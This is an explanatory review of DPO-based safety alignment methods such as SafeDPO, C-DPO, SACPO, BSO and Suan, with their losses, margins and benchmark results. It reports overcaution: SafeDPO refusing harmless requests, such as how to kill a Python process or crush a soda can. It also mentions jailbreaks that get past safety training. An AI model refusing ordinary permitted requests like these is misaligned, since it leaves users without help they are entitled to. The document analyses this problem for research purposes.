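π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r_c(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so this policy never gives an unsafe response. Among safe responses, it still favours the more helpful ones.

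In their proof, Kim and colleagues approach the infinite penalty through a finite one, C. The total probability of unsafe responses falls to ε or below once C is at least

(highest reward − lowest reward) + β log( (1−δ)/δ ) + β log( (1−ε)/ε )

where δ is the smallest share of safe responses that the reference model gives to any prompt. Suppose rewards span 10 points, β is 0.1 and the reference model is safe only 1% of the time. A penalty of 11.9 is then enough to keep unsafe responses below one in a million. For the ideal policy, a penalty slightly larger than the range of rewards works almost as well as an infinite one.

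Training this policy with DPO requires pairs labelled according to r_c, but the annotators ranked responses by helpfulness alone. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the label depends on the gap between the two responses' rewards. If both responses are safe, their rewards are unchanged and the label stays the same. If only one is safe, the gap is infinite and the safe response is always preferred. If both are unsafe, the gap is undefined, and Kim and colleagues drop the pair because the best policy would never give either response.

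The table applies the rule to four invented pairs for a user who asks how to stop a neighbour's loud music.

| Annotators preferred | Annotators rejected | Rule | DPO then favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe: write a polite note | Safe: wear earplugs | Keep | The note |
| Safe: write a polite note | Unsafe: cut the neighbour's power cable | Keep | The note |
| Unsafe: cut the cable, with full instructions | Safe: try to stay calm | Swap | Staying calm |
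| Unsafe: cut the cable | Unsafe: threaten the neighbour | Drop | Neither |

Xu and colleagues had in effect already used this rule when they merged the labels and filtered the pairs in the Tsinghua experiments. Kim and colleagues add the derivation and a safety margin.

### The safety margin

The SafeDPO loss on an edited pair is

loss = −log σ( implicit reward of y⁺ − implicit reward of y⁻ − Δ · (h⁻ − h⁺) )

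where h is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The last term is Δ when a safe response beats an unsafe one, and zero when both are safe.

In the main experiments, Δ was 10. At the start of training, this raises the weight on a safe-unsafe pair from 0.5 to almost 1. The weight falls back to 0.5 only when the gap in implicit reward reaches 10. With β at 0.1, this means the policy's odds of giving the safe response over the unsafe one must be e¹⁰⁰ times the reference model's.

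The margin Δ does not change the best policy, because the loss on these pairs is lowest at an infinite gap whatever the value of Δ. It only makes training push harder towards that gap. If Δ is too large, the weight on these pairs stays near 1 throughout training, which removes the weighting that stops DPO from degenerating. Kim and colleagues found that helpfulness fell when Δ was 50.

### Results on the Safe RLHF data

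The experiments used PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a set of about 27,000 training pairs from the Safe RLHF project. The starting model was Alpaca-7B, fine-tuned on the same data. Kim and colleagues trained three DPO baselines. DPO-Helpful used the helpfulness labels, DPO-Harmless used the harmlessness labels, and DPO-SafeBetter used only pairs whose preferred response was safe. They also ran Safe RLHF and tested the released models for SACPO and its variant P-SACPO.

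On the helpfulness scale, the starting model scores 0 and DPO-Helpful scores 10. The last two columns come from XSTest, which has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| | Helpfulness | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | XSTest: safe on harmful prompts | XSTest: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 45.5% | 53.0% | – | – |
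| DPO-Helpful | 10 | 37.6% | 43.4% | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO-Harmless | 0.5 | 75.7% | 83.8% | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| DPO-SafeBetter | 9.1 | 49.8% | 58.7% | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.2 | 89.0% | 96.6% | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SACPO | 2.8 | 89.6% | 96.1% | 86.0% | 2.4% |
| P-SACPO | 3.9 | 85.5% | 94.1% | 84.5% | 1.2% |
| SafeDPO | 4.6 | 96.9% | 100% | 100% | 12.4% |

SafeDPO was the safest method on every measure and slightly more helpful than Safe RLHF. DPO-SafeBetter, which lacks the swapped pairs and the margin, gave safe responses only half the time. SafeDPO without the margin was about as safe and helpful as Safe RLHF, so the swapped pairs probably account for most of the difference between DPO-SafeBetter and SafeDPO.

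The margin also helps the baselines more than Kim and colleagues suggest when they call its effect modest. Adding a margin of 10 to DPO-Harmless raised its share of safe responses from 76.8% to 93.9%, which is higher than Safe RLHF's share.

Human evaluators rated SafeDPO and Safe RLHF almost the same. On 100 test questions, they rated 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses and 93.2% of Safe RLHF's as safe, and about half of each as helpful. They rated 86.8% of the starting model's responses as helpful, because their instructions counted a direct answer to a harmful question as helpful. GPT-4 tended to give such answers low helpfulness scores and refusals high ones. When a user asked for the best scams, it gave DPO-Helpful's detailed list 1 or 2 out of 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO's refusal 8 to 10. To separate helpfulness from safety, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare only pairs in which both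 responses were safe. It chose SafeDPO's response over Safe RLHF's 60% of the time.

The Safe RLHF baseline may have been unfairly weak. Kim and colleagues cut its batch size to 8 to avoid running out of memory, and small batches had badly hurt PPO on code in the Tsinghua experiments. Its results also varied more between random seeds. Part of its apparent quality came from over-optimisation. Safe RLHF scored 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO 1.3 when the evaluators were nearly identical to the models Safe RLHF had trained against, but this lead disappeared with other evaluators.

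SafeDPO's safety rate stayed between 95.5% and 97.9% for models of 1.5, 3, 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters with the same settings. The models came from several families, and the tests at other sizes had no baselines, so the results show that the same settings work across these models but not how SafeDPO's advantage over other methods changes with scale.

SafeDPO trained about 25 times faster than Safe RLHF, taking 1,388 seconds (23 minutes) compared with 35,200 seconds (almost ten hours). PPO accounted for 94% of Safe RLHF's training time, and the reward and cost models for the rest. SafeDPO also holds two networks in memory instead of six, and doesn't need annotators to rank responses by harmlessness.

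### Refusing harmless requests

SafeDPO fully or partly refused 31 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 8 for Safe RLHF. When asked how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), SafeDPO advised the user to contact an IT professional. When asked how to crush an empty soda can, it warned that this might be dangerous and told users under 18 to consult an adult.

Kim and colleagues attribute this over-refusal to the hard constraint, which makes the model cautious in borderline cases. But the constraint does not favour refusing harmless questions. Ordinary instructions for stopping a program are safe, so r_c leaves their reward unchanged, and the best policy prefers them to an unhelpful refusal. The over-refusal must come from how the network generalises. The swapped pairs train it to prefer cautious answers to detailed ones on harmful prompts, and it seems to do the same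 whenever a prompt contains words such as "kill" and "crush".

### What is left of the hard constraint

The guarantee of zero unsafe responses applies to the best possible policy, not to a trained model. It assumes that the safety labels are correct and that the reference model has at least some minimum probability of responding safely to each prompt. The second assumption is mild, since a model can nearly always refuse.

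A trained model can only approach the best policy, because it always gives every response some probability. Responses missing from the data are a bigger problem, since the Tsinghua counterexample applies to SafeDPO too. A policy can make the harmful answer in the data extremely unlikely while giving substantial probability to another harmful answer that the data doesn't include.

Dropping pairs of two unsafe responses makes this worse. The best policy gives neither response, so their order doesn't matter in theory. But with limited data, it is useful to know that both are unsafe, and SafeDPO discards that information. If every pair for a prompt contains two unsafe responses, the prompt disappears from training, even though the model may be especially likely to cause harm when answering it. A developer could keep the information by writing a refusal and pairing it with each unsafe response.

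Random labelling errors matter less than systematic ones. Suppose 10% of the labels on otherwise identical safe-unsafe pairs are wrong. Without a margin, the loss is lowest at an implicit reward gap of log 9, or about 2.2, instead of infinity. Unsafe responses keep some probability, but with β at 0.1 the policy's odds of giving the safe response over the unsafe one are still 9¹⁰ times the reference model's, or about 3.5 billion times. If annotators consistently mark one kind of harmful response as safe, there are no correct labels to outweigh the errors, and training can reinforce that kind of response. *CompassDPO* (2026) finds DPO safety training sensitive to imperfect labels, because unreliable comparisons distort the updates for a whole batch.

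The SafeDPO model sometimes broke the constraint on unseen prompts. The cost model scored 25 of its 798 test responses as unsafe, and human evaluators rated 5.7% of the responses they saw as unsafe. GPT-4 rated none of the 798 as unsafe, but even if it made no mistakes, the true rate of unsafe responses could be as high as 0.37% (at 95% confidence). A developer using SafeDPO therefore needs the held-out safety tests described for Safe RLHF.

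Applying the rule to new responses from the current policy would at least add more of the policy's own harmful answers to the data. Kim and colleagues did not test this, but iterative DPO raised the safety rate to 99.9% in the Tsinghua experiments.

### Multipliers, stages and margins

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) changes DPO in a different way to limit harm. Its method, C-DPO, uses the Lagrange multiplier λ from Safe RLHF. C-DPO relabels each pair so that the response with the higher value of reward − λ · cost is preferred, runs DPO, and adjusts λ according to whether the average cost is too high. Raising λ makes the safer response preferred in more pairs. For example, if response A has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and response B has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, A is preferred by 2 to 1.5 when λ is 0.5, but B is preferred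 by 2 to 1 when λ is 1.

C-DPO needs a reward model and a cost model to label the pairs, and it limits only the average cost. Liu, Zheng and Sun report that it achieved significantly higher rewards than Safe RLHF under the same limit. A related method, CAN, calculates λ once before training. In Kim and colleagues' tests, 90.6% of responses from CAN's safest version were safe, but it scored only 0.6 for helpfulness. The more helpful versions gave safe responses less than half the time.

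SACPO adds a second stage of DPO instead of a multiplier. The first stage trains for helpfulness with a coefficient β₁, and the resulting policy becomes the reference model for a safety stage with a coefficient β₂. Applying the formula for the best policy twice gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β₁ − cost(x, y)/β₂ )

This is the best policy for reward − λ · cost, where λ = β₁/β₂. If β₁ is 0.1 and β₂ is 0.05, λ is 2. The developer can change the balance between reward and cost by repeating only the second stage, but the penalty remains finite.

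Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, keep SafeDPO's single stage but criticise its margin as a heuristic. They subtract a finite penalty C from the reward of every unsafe response and derive the matching DPO loss. SafeDPO's margin Δ appears in this loss and equals C, so it is the penalty itself, not an optional addition.

That derivation applies to the annotators' original labels, though. Both methods also swap and drop pairs, which has the effect of an infinite penalty, so the derivation doesn't fully justify the loss that either method uses. Kim and colleagues also tested the version it does justify, DPO-Helpful with a margin, and only 51.6% of its responses were safe with a margin of 10. Editing the pairs evidently matters far more in practice than adding the margin.

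BSO also gives safe-unsafe pairs more weight than SafeDPO does. On Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, it was both safer and more helpful than SafeDPO. But the published formula and settings give a safe-unsafe pair an initial weight of about 10¹⁵, compared with 0.5 for a pair of safe responses. Training limits the total size of each update, so if the code follows the formula, the model learns almost nothing from the other pairs in early batches that contain a safe-unsafe pair. Results worsened when C reached 40 or when the setting that controls the extra weight reached 0.6. Nguyen and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, which heavier safety weights could easily increase.

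A single margin can also leave some kinds of harm poorly controlled. If a model is 99% safe in 13 categories of harm and 60% safe in the fourteenth, its average is still 96%, close to SafeDPO's. *Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) gives each category its own margin, which grows while the model gives unsafe responses in that category and shrinks once it improves. Yang and colleagues compared this method with six other preference methods on two models, and report better average safety and helpfulness and a smaller gap between the best and worst categories.

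### Suan and the price of fewer refusals

In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) argue that DPO and SafeDPO lower the quality of a model's answers and make it refuse too often. They attribute this to a loss that constrains only the gap between two responses, which allows likelihood displacement. Their method, also called Suan, adds a separate penalty for each response whose probability moves away from the reference model's, so the model is penalised if both responses become less likely.

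They fine-tuned eight base models on Alpaca data and then trained them on safety pairs with each method. The table gives averages over the eight models, calculated from the published results. HarmBench contains harmful requests, while XSTest and OR-Bench measure refusals of harmless ones. A language model scored answer quality from 1 to 5.

| | HarmBench: harmful answers | XSTest: refused | OR-Bench: refused | Quality on AlpacaEval |
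|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 39.6% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.9 |
| IPO | 26.3% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 4.3 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.2 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.4 |

Suan refused far fewer harmless requests than SafeDPO, but gave harmful answers more than twice as often. Suan's loss function helps explain both results. If a safe and an unsafe response start out equally likely, the loss is lowest when the safe one becomes only about 13 times as likely as the unsafe one, so Suan does not enforce the hard constraint even in theory. SafeDPO's loss keeps falling as this ratio grows.

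The comparison probably exaggerates SafeDPO's faults. Cherednichenko and Klypa trained a small set of added weights at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, whereas Kim and colleagues used 10⁻⁶. Added weights usually need a higher rate, but 200 times higher may be too much for SafeDPO. Training with SafeDPO cut the Gemma-2 model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 64% to 33%, which looks more like damage to the model than caution. Cherednichenko and Klypa also chose Suan's settings using some of the benchmarks in the comparison.

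### How well DPO-trained refusals generalise

A model can refuse the harmful prompts it saw in training and still comply when someone rephrases them. Prompts written to get around safety training are called jailbreaks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, link this weakness to overfitting. For each response in 20,000 safety pairs, they measured how much seeing the prompt reduced the model's uncertainty about the next token. They then split the pairs in half by how much this measure differed between the preferred and rejected responses, and ran DPO on each half.

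Training on the half with larger differences produced larger gaps in implicit reward but less safe models. For Mistral-7B, training on the more balanced half gave scores 1.3 percentage points better on StrongReject, a jailbreak test, and 4 points better on XSTest. A growing reward gap is therefore a poor sign of safety, which matters for methods such as SafeDPO that deliberately enlarge it. These score differences are small, however, and the halves may also have differed in other ways, such as the length or detail of the responses.

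Their remedy, B-DPO, reduces the weight of whichever response scores higher on the model's measure. With the strength setting at 1, if the preferred response scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1, the weight of the preferred response's term is halved. They report that B-DPO improved the safety of Qwen2-7B-Instruct on StrongReject by 8% over the baseline methods.

Another remedy is to train refusal separately. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) splits DPO's objective into one that trains the model to refuse robustly and one that makes it unlearn harmful knowledge. DPO's loss can become small when training makes a harmful answer much less likely without making the model refuse, or when it makes one refusal more likely but the model can still give other harmful answers.

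In some cases the model may learn mainly the style of the safe responses. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) tested models that read images and text on requests that were dangerous because of their consequences, not the user's stated intent. DPO helped the weaker models, but the gains shrank as the models became more capable, and it made Qwen3-VL perform worse. In that model, 56% of the tokens whose probabilities changed most were punctuation.

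Some of these failures come from the training setup rather than the DPO loss. The B-DPO experiments trained Qwen and Mistral models on response pairs that other models had written, so distribution shift may explain part of the overfitting. The order of the data and the choice of reference model also matter. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) kept DPO but ordered the pairs by difficulty and updated the reference model during training. Averaged over three model families, this reduced harmful responses to unfamiliar prompts by 16% and successful jailbreaks by 20%.

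### Does on-policy training do better?

The direct comparisons don't show a clear advantage for on-policy training. Safe RLHF responded safely to 84.5% of XSTest's harmful prompts and DPO-Harmless to 81.5%, a difference of six prompts. Safe RLHF refused 3.2% of the harmless prompts and DPO-Harmless 4.0%, a difference of two. SafeDPO was safer than both but refused more of the harmless prompts. In Janiak and colleagues' experiments, DPO gave fewer harmful answers than PPO on one unfamiliar set of prompts and slightly more on another.

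Jailbreaks also work on models trained with reinforcement learning. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, found that models were vulnerable after supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO. They ran experiments in which they intervened on the models, and concluded that the models often refuse without reasoning about why a request is harmful. Training on new responses to the same prompts wouldn't necessarily fix this, because a model can earn a high safety reward by reacting to obvious warning words. On-policy training is more likely to help if the prompts include new attacks, as they did in the later rounds of Safe RLHF.

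*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) warns that over-refusal can also result from stronger on-policy safety training, and uses different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts. The reward prioritises safety on harmful prompts but takes the minimum across the scores on harmless ones, so a safe but useless refusal receives a low reward. The method also applies the KL penalty only to harmless prompts, which keeps the model's ordinary answers close to those of the reference model while allowing its answers to harmful requests to change freely. A developer using DPO could pursue the same goal by adding pairs in which a useful answer to a harmless question is preferred to a refusal.
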